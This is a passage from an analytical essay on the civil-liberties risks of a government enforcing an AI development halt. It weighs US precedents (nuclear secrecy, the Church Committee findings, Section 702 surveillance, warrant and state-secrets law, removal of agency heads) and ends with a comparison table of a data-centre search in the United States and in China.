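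Officials also used secrecy to hide wrongdoing even when disclosing it would have revealed nothing about weapons. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all of them apparently without informed consent. In a 1947 memorandum, the Commission told staff to classify documents about human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A New Mexico newspaper reporter revealed most of the patients' names in 1993, and a presidential inquiry followed.

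The nuclear secrecy rule is still in force 80 years later, which supports the fear that such powers become permanent. But it never grew into a general censorship of science, and its main victims were people who worked in nuclear research or were unknowingly used as subjects in it. The precedent is discouraging for AI researchers, who would be in the physicists' position, but much less so for everyone else.

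### Nuclear command and the presidency

The bomb also changed who decides on war. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman barred any further atomic attack without his express order. This rule at first restrained the generals, but once missiles could cross the world in half an hour, it gave the president a power that no legislature had time to share. A president today can order a nuclear launch without the consent of Congress, the courts or the cabinet.

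The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb remade the presidency. In his account, presidents learned from the wartime Manhattan Project that they could spend about $2 billion and build a secret industry while only a few members of Congress knew. The need to guard the bomb and be ready to use it at any moment then justified security clearances, spy agencies, foreign bases and covert operations. He says citizens came to regard the president as their own commander in a permanent war. Wills traces this growth in presidential power from Truman's undeclared war in Korea to the powers George W. Bush claimed after 2001.

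Other writers trace the growth of presidential power to causes other than the bomb. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., in *The Imperial Presidency* (1973), traced presidential war-making back to the early republic and emphasized the Korean War, in which the bomb was never used. John Yoo, a former Justice Department lawyer who had defended Bush's wartime powers, argued in *Crisis and Command*, published at about the same time as Wills's book, that the strongest presidents had claimed such powers since George Washington. Earlier history gives this objection some support. Before the bomb existed, Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge imprisonment, and Franklin Roosevelt interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent.

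Wills is more convincing about how long the powers last. Lincoln's and Roosevelt's emergencies ended when their wars did, but the bomb gave later presidents an emergency with no obvious end. A halt on AI could also create an open-ended emergency. Even so, Congress forced Richard Nixon to resign in August 1974, when he controlled thousands of nuclear warheads.

The argument from speed also applies poorly to AI. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so a president who wanted to bomb a foreign data centre could usually wait for a vote. A claim to sole authority would be hardest to resist during an AI-run cyberattack, which might leave only minutes to respond.

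### What the Church Committee found

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho investigated what American intelligence agencies had done at home. It found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over 20 years, and that the FBI kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. From 1956 the FBI had also run COINTELPRO, a set of secret operations to disrupt political groups. They first targeted the Communist Party, and later the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalists and opponents of the Vietnam War. The FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

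Officials had justified much of this as a search for communist influence. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether communists had infiltrated it. According to a report from the first year, the organisation tended to steer clear of communists, and nothing the FBI found later contradicted this. But an investigator can never prove that a group has no secret communists, so each year without evidence could justify another year of looking. Officials enforcing a ban on dangerous AI research could reason the same way, since nobody can prove that a group of scientists is not helping with such research.

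The history of American wartime censorship suggests that secrecy affects how long a security power lasts more than size does. During the Second World War, a federal Office of Censorship employed more than 14,000 people and read mail crossing the border. The public knew about it, and it closed within months of Japan's surrender. Military censors had also been reading international telegrams, and in August 1945 the army quietly asked the telegraph companies to keep handing over copies. The companies agreed, and the arrangement, later code-named SHAMROCK, lasted until 1975. By its last years, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

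Neither the agencies nor their ordinary overseers exposed these programmes. COINTELPRO became public after activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971, and a newspaper story about the CIA led to the Senate inquiry. Substantial corrections followed. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court to approve national security wiretaps. The attorney general issued new rules in 1976, and the FBI closed most of its domestic security investigations within a few years.

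These abuses badly harmed the people and movements the agencies targeted, but they did not end free elections or stop the civil rights movement from winning. They are good evidence that secrecy allows slow damage to liberty, but weak evidence that a surveillance agency will overthrow the government it serves.

### Surveillance after September 2001

About 23 years after the reforms, President Bush secretly bypassed them. In October 2001 he authorised the NSA to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without a court order when it suspected a link to terrorism, and to collect records of phone calls and internet traffic in bulk. The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. In 2008 Congress passed a law that, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), codified key parts of the programme.

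A secret security power can end, but the NSA collected phone records in bulk for about 14 years and stopped only after a leak. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, disclosed the programme in 2013. In 2014 a government oversight board reported that it could find no terrorism investigation in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the provision behind it expired in 2020.

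Other security powers spread openly to ordinary crime. The Patriot Act of October 2001 let federal agents search a property and tell the owner later. Congress presented the Act as an answer to terrorism, but this power applied to any federal crime. The federal courts counted 11,129 requests to use it or extend its use in the year to September 2013. Of these, 9,401 concerned drugs and 51 concerned terrorism.

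### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of FISA, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. No judge approves the individual targets. The agencies also keep messages these foreigners send to Americans, and the FBI can later search its share of the collection for those Americans' names or email addresses. Critics say these searches let the FBI get around the warrant it would otherwise need.

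Most of the problems came from the FBI's searches. According to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), reviewers found few problems in the early years but a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016. Many were run by staff who misunderstood the rules and searched large batches of names at once. AP lists searches about the January 2021 Capitol riot, the 2020 racial justice protests, and state and federal politicians. The Record adds a member of the House Intelligence Committee.

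Yet a surveillance programme aimed at foreigners is poorly suited to watching a domestic movement. The Section 702 programme cannot lawfully target anyone inside the United States. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, unanimously concluded in 2014 that it would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent". PCLOB reported in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) that the FBI could search material from only about 3 per cent of the programme's foreign targets in 2025.

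### Counting the FBI's searches

Since 2021 the government has published how many times a year the FBI searches the collection for Americans' data. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives the latest figures. The FBI's counting year runs from December to November.

| Year | Searches for Americans' data | Changes that affect the comparison |
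|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 or 3,394,053 | From summer, staff must choose to include Section 702 data instead of getting it automatically |
| 2022 | 119,383 | The FBI counts each search term once, however often staff use it |
| 2023 | 57,094 | From September, staff must write a justification before searching |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, a supervisor or lawyer must approve each search first |
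| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI begins to count searches made through a filter |

The Record gives the lower figure for 2021, and the higher one is the sum of two half-yearly totals in PCLOB's report. Repeated search terms probably explain the difference. Either total is far higher than the number of people the FBI was interested in. One user ran several huge batches of searches to find possible victims of Russian hackers, and these account for almost all the searches in the first half of the year.

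Even the later figures are counts of search terms, not people. ODNI explains that one American may have ten search terms, such as a passport number and several email addresses. If a single term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. The Record reports that only 28 per cent of searches returned any data in 2025.

The count has also missed some searches. From 2014, the FBI's main system let analysts filter the results of a search to find the messages of a particular person, who might be American. Nobody recorded these uses of the filter, and in February 2025 the Justice Department decided that each was a separate search. PCLOB thinks the risk to privacy was probably minimal, since the filter nearly always showed messages the analyst had already retrieved. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues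 that staff at the FBI, CIA and NSA can use filters to read Americans' messages without that use being audited or counted in the yearly totals.

Both could be right. The filter may have revealed little new to the analyst, but it also turned a search for messages from strangers into a search for one American, without a written reason. Some of the rise in 2025 may also come from including searches that the FBI previously didn't count.

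The long decline still looks real. DOJ OIG found that the FBI no longer appeared to be making widespread improper searches, and 98.66 per cent of searches complied with the rules in the year after Congress tightened them in April 2024. At that rate, about 100 of the searches in 2025 would have been improper, many because of typing errors. The inspector general cautioned that one year was too short to show that the problem had ended. The Justice Department also told PCLOB that some agents may be going through the material by hand to avoid the paperwork, so a fall in searches doesn't necessarily mean that agents are reading less of it.

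### New purposes for the same collection

The programme grew while the FBI was searching less. ODNI reports that the number of foreign targets rose 30 per cent, from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. Supporters had mostly defended the programme as a protection against terrorism, but in 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to its purposes, and the surveillance court approved the change a year later. The NSA had begun checking foreign travellers for links to terrorism and now checks them for links to drugs as well.

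FBI searches about politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The FBI may run such a search to warn a politician that foreign hackers are targeting them, so the increase does not show abuse, but it makes the approvals for these searches more important.

The extension of security powers to drug cases was lawful and public, and drug overdoses kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. AI enforcement powers would probably spread the same way, and critics who look only for secret abuse would miss it. Once an agency can trace every advanced chip and question its owner, a legislator will ask it to help find online fraudsters or makers of child abuse images, and each request will sound reasonable.

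### The lapse of June 2026

Congress wrote an expiry date into Section 702, and the law lapsed on 12 June 2026 after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Democrats refused to extend it while Bill Pulte, a Trump loyalist without known national security experience, was acting director of national intelligence.

Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that the special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and that the law lets collection run until the latest approval ends. The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the present director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

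Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the leading Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew FISA Section 702 before the new Congress met, while Senator Ron Wyden was holding out for major reforms, including a warrant requirement. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), nobody had settled as of 18 November whether the renewal would go into the annual defence bill.

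Legislators were also debating without one of the most relevant documents, a secret opinion from March in which the surveillance court criticised the search filters. By law the government had to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reported that it was still secret in late October. The expiry date gave Congress bargaining power, but the executive still controlled some of what Congress knew.

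### Lasswell's forecast and Friedberg's answer

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell described in "The Garrison State" how modern war might make "specialists on violence" the ruling group. Bombers had made every citizen a target, so he expected governments to discipline every citizen. Plebiscites would replace real elections, and the state would direct work and manage opinion to keep the country ready for war. He offered this as a possibility to guard against. His argument applies to any danger that reaches everybody and never goes away, and supporters of a halt describe superintelligence in those terms.

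The United States then faced such a danger for more than 40 years without becoming a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) explains that Americans distrusted central power, the Constitution gave opponents many ways to block it, and business and other groups had strong reasons to resist. Congress repeatedly refused to make military training universal, and the draft ended in 1973. Plans to move factories away from likely targets had little effect. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies instead of taking over industry. Defence spending fell from about 14 per cent of the economy in 1953 to under 5 per cent by the late 1970s. Friedberg thinks these limits helped the United States win the Cold War, because they spared it the burdens that wore down the Soviet economy.

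His evidence is the best available reply to the claim that a permanent threat must produce a permanent tyranny. But he studied taxes, soldiers, factories and research, which citizens and companies could see. During the same years, and under the same Constitution, the FBI and CIA ran the programmes that the Church Committee later exposed. Distrust of the state restrained the activities people noticed, but SHAMROCK cost taxpayers little and most people had never heard of it.

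The restraints Friedberg describes would apply to part of the work of enforcing an AI halt. AI companies would lose enormous sums and fight the rules at every step, and anyone ordered to move a cluster would notice the burden. Intelligence work and files on researchers would cost far less than the Cold War army did, and most voters would never notice them. So the resistance Friedberg describes would probably protect the owners of chips better than the people who use them.

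### Inspecting objects without policing the public

The federal government has monitored nuclear plants, a dangerous technology, for decades without turning its resident inspectors into a general police force. The inspectors work in dozens of communities and may go almost anywhere in their plants, and their regulator publishes most of their reports.

Their best-known failure was leniency. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The regulator had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to save the company money, according to the regulator's own inspector general. Inspectors who work beside an industry for years may become too friendly to it, which would endanger an AI halt rather than civil liberty.

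Guarding nuclear reactors has led to some policing of people. Anyone who wants to work unescorted in an American nuclear plant must pass an FBI records check and a psychological assessment, take random drug tests, and accept that supervisors will watch for strange behaviour. These rules cover tens of thousands of people. They have not spread beyond those who want access to the plants, because someone who cannot get to a reactor cannot use it. Researchers can use their knowledge of how to train an AI model anywhere, so rules for them would have to apply outside the workplace too.

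Chemical weapons inspections are a closer match in one respect, because the treaty covers factories that make ordinary products. International inspectors have visited thousands of industrial sites since 1997 without threatening anyone's freedom. The American law that carries out the treaty, however, forbids any person to use a chemical weapon. Prosecutors applied it to Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of her husband's lover and caused a minor burn. The Supreme Court threw out her conviction in 2014. If a law against dangerous AI were equally broad, a prosecutor could use it against a student who ran a banned program.

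Monitoring objects has led governments to monitor the people who handle them, but not usually the wider public. It has also led to criminal laws that are occasionally applied to other people. For AI, the important question is how many people count as handling it.

### The problem with choosing famous abuses

Frightening precedents are easy to list because the Church Committee documented many of them. Officials who use their powers without incident, such as meat inspectors, get little attention. A reader who knows only COINTELPRO and the Snowden leaks will therefore overestimate how often security powers go wrong.

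Secrecy produces the opposite error. SHAMROCK ran for 30 years before the public heard of it, so a review of known abuses in 1974 would have missed it. GAO (2026), the audit agency of Congress, notes that the FBI today relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules for "assessments", its preliminary inquiries, and the FBI acknowledges that this probably undercounts them. Nuclear plant inspection seems safe and has published reports, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety for programmes with fewer published reports.

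Section 702 comes closest to avoiding both errors, because the government publishes totals and auditors check every search that the FBI identifies as concerning an American. But DOJ OIG credits outside oversight with exposing the abuses, and that oversight has since weakened. The FBI's internal audit office lost its independent status and has long been short of staff. PCLOB's latest review is a staff report because the Board no longer had enough members to vote on it.

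All these cases also come from a country that stayed democratic, so they cannot show how often such powers help to destroy a democracy. If democracy had collapsed, there might have been no committee to publish the findings. The cases cannot separate the effect of the powers from that of the fears behind them either. Even without COINTELPRO, fear of communism would probably have led the country to harass its radicals in other ways.

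### How far the cases transfer to AI

The rules for chips in the MIRI draft agreement resemble those for nuclear and chemical inspection. An inspector can count chips, the owners are mostly companies with good lawyers, and a regulator could publish most of what it found. Judging by the nuclear and chemical cases, the powers over large data centres would probably stay confined to AI. The risk of their spreading would grow if the size limit on unmonitored clusters fell low enough to cover hardware in private homes.

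The draft's rules for researchers resemble the nuclear clearance system but are worse in two ways. Physicists were vetted only if they wanted access to secrets, and could avoid it by working on something else, whereas the draft would cover people who have never asked for access to anything. Nuclear weapons science began inside a secret wartime project, but AI research developed in universities and companies that published much of it, so the state would have to treat work that thousands of people now do openly as suspect. Oppenheimer's case is a warning of what can happen to an expert who gives unwelcome advice.

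Intelligence gathering to enforce the halt would resemble collection under Section 702, and the most likely misuse is the same. Agencies would collect messages to find foreign violators, Americans' messages would be among them, and someone would later want to search those for another reason. A law could forbid such searches from the start, or allow them only for violations of the halt. With Section 702, Congress let the collection grow for years before it restricted the searches.

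AI would remove a practical limit that protected people in every earlier case, which was how much the agencies' staff could listen to or read. The FBI needed agents to listen to its wiretaps, and the NSA's analysts could read only a fraction of the telegrams they received. Existing language models, which the government would keep under a halt, could read everything an agency collected and summarise it by person. The agency might then never need to search for an American by name, so a yearly count of such searches could fall to zero while the agency read more of Americans' communications.

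## Whether courts and legislatures could check the enforcing state

Judges and legislators reined in most of the American surveillance programmes that went wrong, but usually years later and after a leak. A hypothetical case helps show whether they could act sooner against an AI enforcement agency. Suppose a foreign intelligence service tells the National Security Agency that a company in Ohio is secretly training a forbidden model on 2,000 H100s, and the FBI wants to search the company's data centre and take the chips.

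### Legal authority for the search

The FBI would need a law to enforce. Many treaties have no direct effect in American courts, so Congress would probably have to make the prohibited training a crime or give an agency power to inspect. If the president acted alone, an AI company could cite the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure ruling. Harry Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War, and the Court ruled against him 55 days later because Congress had not authorised the seizure. That precedent would protect AI companies only until Congress passed an enforcement law.

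Until then, a president might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president may investigate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreigner has any interest. That might cover a data centre with foreign investors, but probably not a wholly American one. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not let a president impose tariffs. Three of those six justices added that even in an emergency a president needs clear permission from Congress for so sweeping a power. That part of the opinion lacked a majority, so it does not bind lower courts, and the decision did not change the power to block property.

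The ruling came more than a year after the first tariffs. By then the government had collected over $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and within hours of the ruling it imposed replacement tariffs under a different law. An importer can get a refund, but an AI company that lost its chips for a year would probably lose its customers too.

Congress can also write a law so broadly that only official promises limit it. In 2024 it required more kinds of companies to help with Section 702 surveillance, because the surveillance court had ruled that some important intermediaries were not covered by the old definition. Critics feared that the new definition would cover small businesses. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), the Justice Department has given assurances that it applies the definition only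 to the services that the court had excluded. A later administration could drop that policy without Congress's approval.

### Whether the FBI would need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court usually requires a warrant even for business premises. It makes an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that they will be inspected. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard, the Court set three conditions for inspections without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, it must need to inspect without a warrant, and the statute must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion.

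The Court has kept this exception narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to add hotels and said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Congress could try to add large AI clusters by licensing them and listing what inspectors may check. If the courts agreed, an inspector could count chips and read power meters without a warrant, but would probably still need one to open customers' files.

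Congress was more cautious in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials must first ask a plant's owner to admit the international inspectors. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, a federal magistrate judge can issue an administrative warrant. To get one, officials must show that they chose the plant by neutral criteria, but they need not suspect any wrongdoing. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal warrant, based on probable cause to suspect a violation. Congress also kept staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies off the inspection teams, so that a treaty visit would not turn into a search for other offences.

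These rules would suit AI inspections fairly well, though the stricter procedure for challenge inspections is untested because no country has ever requested one under the convention. The 1998 Act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A president could use a similar clause in an AI law to hide a forbidden project in a military data centre.

Courts would also have less time to review an inspection than under the chemical weapons treaty, which can give a country up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before it must let them into a suspected site. The MIRI draft agreement allows 24 hours from the council's call for an inspection. A judge can issue a warrant in less than a day, but would have little time to question the evidence.

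### How a judge would assess secret evidence

In the Ohio case, the judge would hear only from the government. In its sworn statement, the FBI might say little more than that a reliable foreign service had reported illegal training. Judges can accept a tip if other evidence supports it, and a data centre produces plenty of evidence, such as electricity bills and records of chip purchases. If the law required officials to include such evidence in the sworn statement, the judge could test the tip without learning its source.

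Judges who hear only one side can miss serious mistakes. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four applications. The court does better when it invites an outside lawyer to argue against the government. The Volokh Conspiracy credits one such lawyer with alerting the court to the risk that checks on foreign travellers would expose Americans' identities, which led to limits on what the NSA may pass on. The blog's contributor thinks the limits may go too far, but they show that an opposing lawyer can change the result even in a secret court.

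The FBI might also search without a warrant, which police may do when they have good reason to think that evidence is about to disappear. Officials could make that argument in almost every AI case, because a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. Congress could respond by letting officials cut a site's network connection immediately but requiring a warrant for anything more.

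### Challenging the search afterwards

The company would know about the search, so it could ask a court to return its chips. It would have the best chance of seeing the evidence if prosecutors charged someone. Under a 1980 law on classified information in criminal trials, a judge can make the government either give the defence a fair substitute for the secret evidence or lose some or all of its case. If the FBI took the chips and never charged anyone, the government would not face that choice. An agency that cared more about stopping the training than punishing it would often have no reason to prosecute.

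In a civil case, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court established the modern privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the justices accepted this claim without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no details of the equipment. A judge can ask to read such documents privately, but *Reynolds* discourages this when the danger to national security seems plausible, as it usually would in a case about superintelligence.

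Customers whose files the FBI copied would have a harder time challenging this in court, because they might never find out. To sue in federal court, people need standing, which requires showing that the government's action has harmed them or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists argued that Section 702 surveillance probably caught their calls to foreigners. The Supreme Court rejected their case by five votes to four because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". They could not prove this because the programme was secret.

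The government had assured the Court that prosecutors would notify defendants when using such evidence against them, and that those defendants could then challenge the programme. But prosecutors did not start giving that notice until later in 2013. A law that required officials to notify everyone whose files they had read, after a delay if necessary, would let customers go to court.

### Secrets that belong to another country

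The Ohio tip came from abroad, which makes it harder to check than the NSA's own intelligence. If the tip fell under the intelligence-sharing rule that Scher and colleagues suggest for findings about researchers, the foreign service could keep it even from oversight bodies. The FBI could tell a Senate committee that it had good evidence for the search but the foreign service would not let senators see it, which would leave the committee unable to tell a mistaken tip from an invented one.

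Secrecy owed to a foreign partner has already limited parliamentary oversight in Germany. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, a parliamentary inquiry asked for the list of search terms that the NSA had given German intelligence to use. The government refused because the list was American, and Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016. But in 2020 the court told legislators to ensure that promises to foreign partners did not prevent independent oversight of German intelligence.

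A treaty could solve much of the problem by treating each country's judges and oversight committees as part of the government that receives the information. China might then share less, for fear of leaks from Congress. But without such a clause, American officials could avoid scrutiny of a domestic search by getting the tip that led to it from a partner country instead of gathering the information themselves.

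### What Congress could do

Congress can withhold funding, hold hearings and demand documents, and its intelligence committees may see most secrets. For the most sensitive covert operations, however, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders. In 2003 one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, told the vice president in a handwritten letter that he could not evaluate the NSA's warrantless surveillance because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A senator who learned of a plan to sabotage a foreign AI training run would need technical advice even more.

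Congress has its strongest bargaining position when a law is about to expire, because the president needs its votes to renew it. After members blocked an extension of surveillance powers under Section 702 in June 2026, partly over Bill Pulte's appointment, Trump soon announced another nominee for intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to Common Dreams' *As Spying Renewal Stalls in Congress, Trump Pulls Plug on Pulte*. But opponents of the extension did not get the privacy reforms they had also wanted, and the surveillance continued anyway.

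An expiry date on AI enforcement would put more pressure on a president if inspections stopped that day, but it would also give violators a date to wait for. KIOS reported the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, and most legislators hesitate to let something that valuable lapse. They would be even more reluctant if officials said that a week's gap could let someone build a superintelligence. A safer design would let inspections of declared data centres continue after the deadline, but suspend files on researchers and searches of Americans' messages.

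If the law granting the enforcement powers had no expiry date, Congress would need to pass a new law to take them back. The president could veto that law, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. A bare majority could therefore create an enforcement agency that a later bare majority could not abolish if the president objected.

### Whether the public would find out

*US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sued in late November for the surveillance court's March 2026 opinion on Section 702, which was then 72 days past its legal deadline for publication. EPIC says the opinion describes "major compliance problems" and that the court's order is the only legal document allowing the programme to continue.

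The government has so far faced no obvious penalty for missing the deadline. Congress could create one, for example by having an agency's search authority lapse if the court's rulings stay unpublished for more than a set time.

### Banning research and publication

Suppose the company in Ohio wanted to publish a more efficient way of training a model instead of training one itself. Governments can forbid a training run as dangerous conduct, much as they forbid unlicensed explosives, but writing about how to do one is speech, which the First Amendment protects. Judges are especially hostile to orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

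The main exception is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the case over Howard Morland's magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from interviews and public sources, but the government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made the information secret. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while a mistaken ruling in its favor could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

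The order lasted about six months. The government dropped the case in September after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right. The case suggests that a judge who fears extinction may accept censorship, and that a ban may fail once several people can work out the secret for themselves.

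A stronger precedent for a research ban is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving training or expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The MIRI draft's ban on funding and teaching forbidden research resembles that law. But the Court did not suggest that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations, and it stressed that the law left people free to speak independently. An American professor teaching American students would have a much stronger case than the plaintiffs in *Holder* did.

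Judges would also ask whether researchers could tell what was illegal. Due process requires criminal laws to give fair warning, so the government would have to describe the banned techniques. Violators could learn what to try from a detailed list, but a vague one would frighten people away from harmless work, and courts might strike it down. Congress would have the best chance in court if it banned only a short list of methods that directly reduce the cost of training dangerous models. Such a ban would leave researchers free to criticise the government's claims about danger, but it might not slow progress enough to keep the hardware limits useful.

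### Whether the agency could be independent

In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal without good cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled that decision by six votes to three and held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to him, so that voters can hold him responsible for what they do.

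An AI inspectorate would almost certainly fall under the new rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the work the Court treats as executive, including making rules for private parties, judging violations and suing in the government's name. The same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new agency would lack. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the obvious model for the inspectorate, are also much less secure in their posts than they seemed. Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025, a year before the decision.

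Congress could still make the agency harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a larger majority than the president's party holds, before a commission can act. For example, if three of an inspectorate's five members came from the president's party, Congress could require four votes to order a raid. A president could dismiss the other two, but the inspectorate would then have too few members to order a raid until the Senate approved new ones. These requirements would slow the agency down, and a president who wanted to act quickly could send the FBI instead unless the law forbade it.

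A quorum requirement can also cripple a body that is meant to watch the government. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews surveillance programmes but cannot order anyone to stop them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its Democratic members, leaving one Republican. The Record reported that the Board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue approved work. A district judge ruled that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but in July 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling. According to Bloomberg Law, the court reasoned that a law must explicitly restrict the president's power of dismissal, and the Board's statute does not.

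The case is still undecided. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the members' lawyer told the appeals court that Congress had shown it wanted the Board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office and deleting a crucial clause from its statute. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) warns that the outcome could affect other agencies.

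*Slaughter* leaves some room for a watchdog, because its rule on presidential removal need not cover a body that exercises no executive power. Congress could create a board that only inspects and reports, state that the president cannot dismiss its members without cause, and let any single member start an inquiry. Nobody yet knows whether the justices would accept such a board. Congress could more safely use its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office, or require approval from judges, who hold office for life.

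Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, offer limited protection. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. The attorney general can also stop the Justice Department's inspector general from pursuing some national security matters, but must explain the decision to Congress.

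### The Super Intelligence Force

Authority over AI in the American government has been moving towards the White House. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, created in October 2026, reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its report is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027 if the period began with his announcement. Clayton leads the force, and his deputies include the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

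The Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating committee, and no public document gives it power to inspect a data centre, license a model or punish a company. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter gives it the job of recommending a stronger federal response to AI incidents under existing authorities. It will also consider whether laboratories should have to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Hindustan Times quoted Democratic criticism that the Force lacked congressional authorisation.

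Since then, it has mostly added committees rather than powers. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported that it set up groups on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement at its first meeting. The Justice Department's own task force may matter more. According to the law firm Bracewell, under that task force's founding memorandum, prosecutors should notify it, if it asks, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. This may prevent duplicated work, but it also gives political appointees a chance to protect a friendly company or pursue a hostile one.

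Officials can also influence companies without using formal power. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton said that after Anthropic's AI agents submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website, the government immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repetition. That request was reasonable, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may also obey an unreasonable one. An informal request needs no statute or warrant and leaves a judge little to review.

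### The same search in China

China would be the other main enforcing state under the MIRI draft. Its Communist Party controls the courts, the legislature and the security services, so a search of a data centre in Hangzhou would meet far fewer obstacles than one in Ohio.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the search | A judge, with exceptions for emergencies and closely regulated industries | The police or state security agency itself |
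| Challenging it | Independent courts, though the government can withhold secrets | Courts under Party leadership, which cannot hear suits over acts of state in defence or foreign affairs |
| Legislative oversight | Committees that the president's opponents may control | The National People's Congress, whose full sessions have never voted down a bill |
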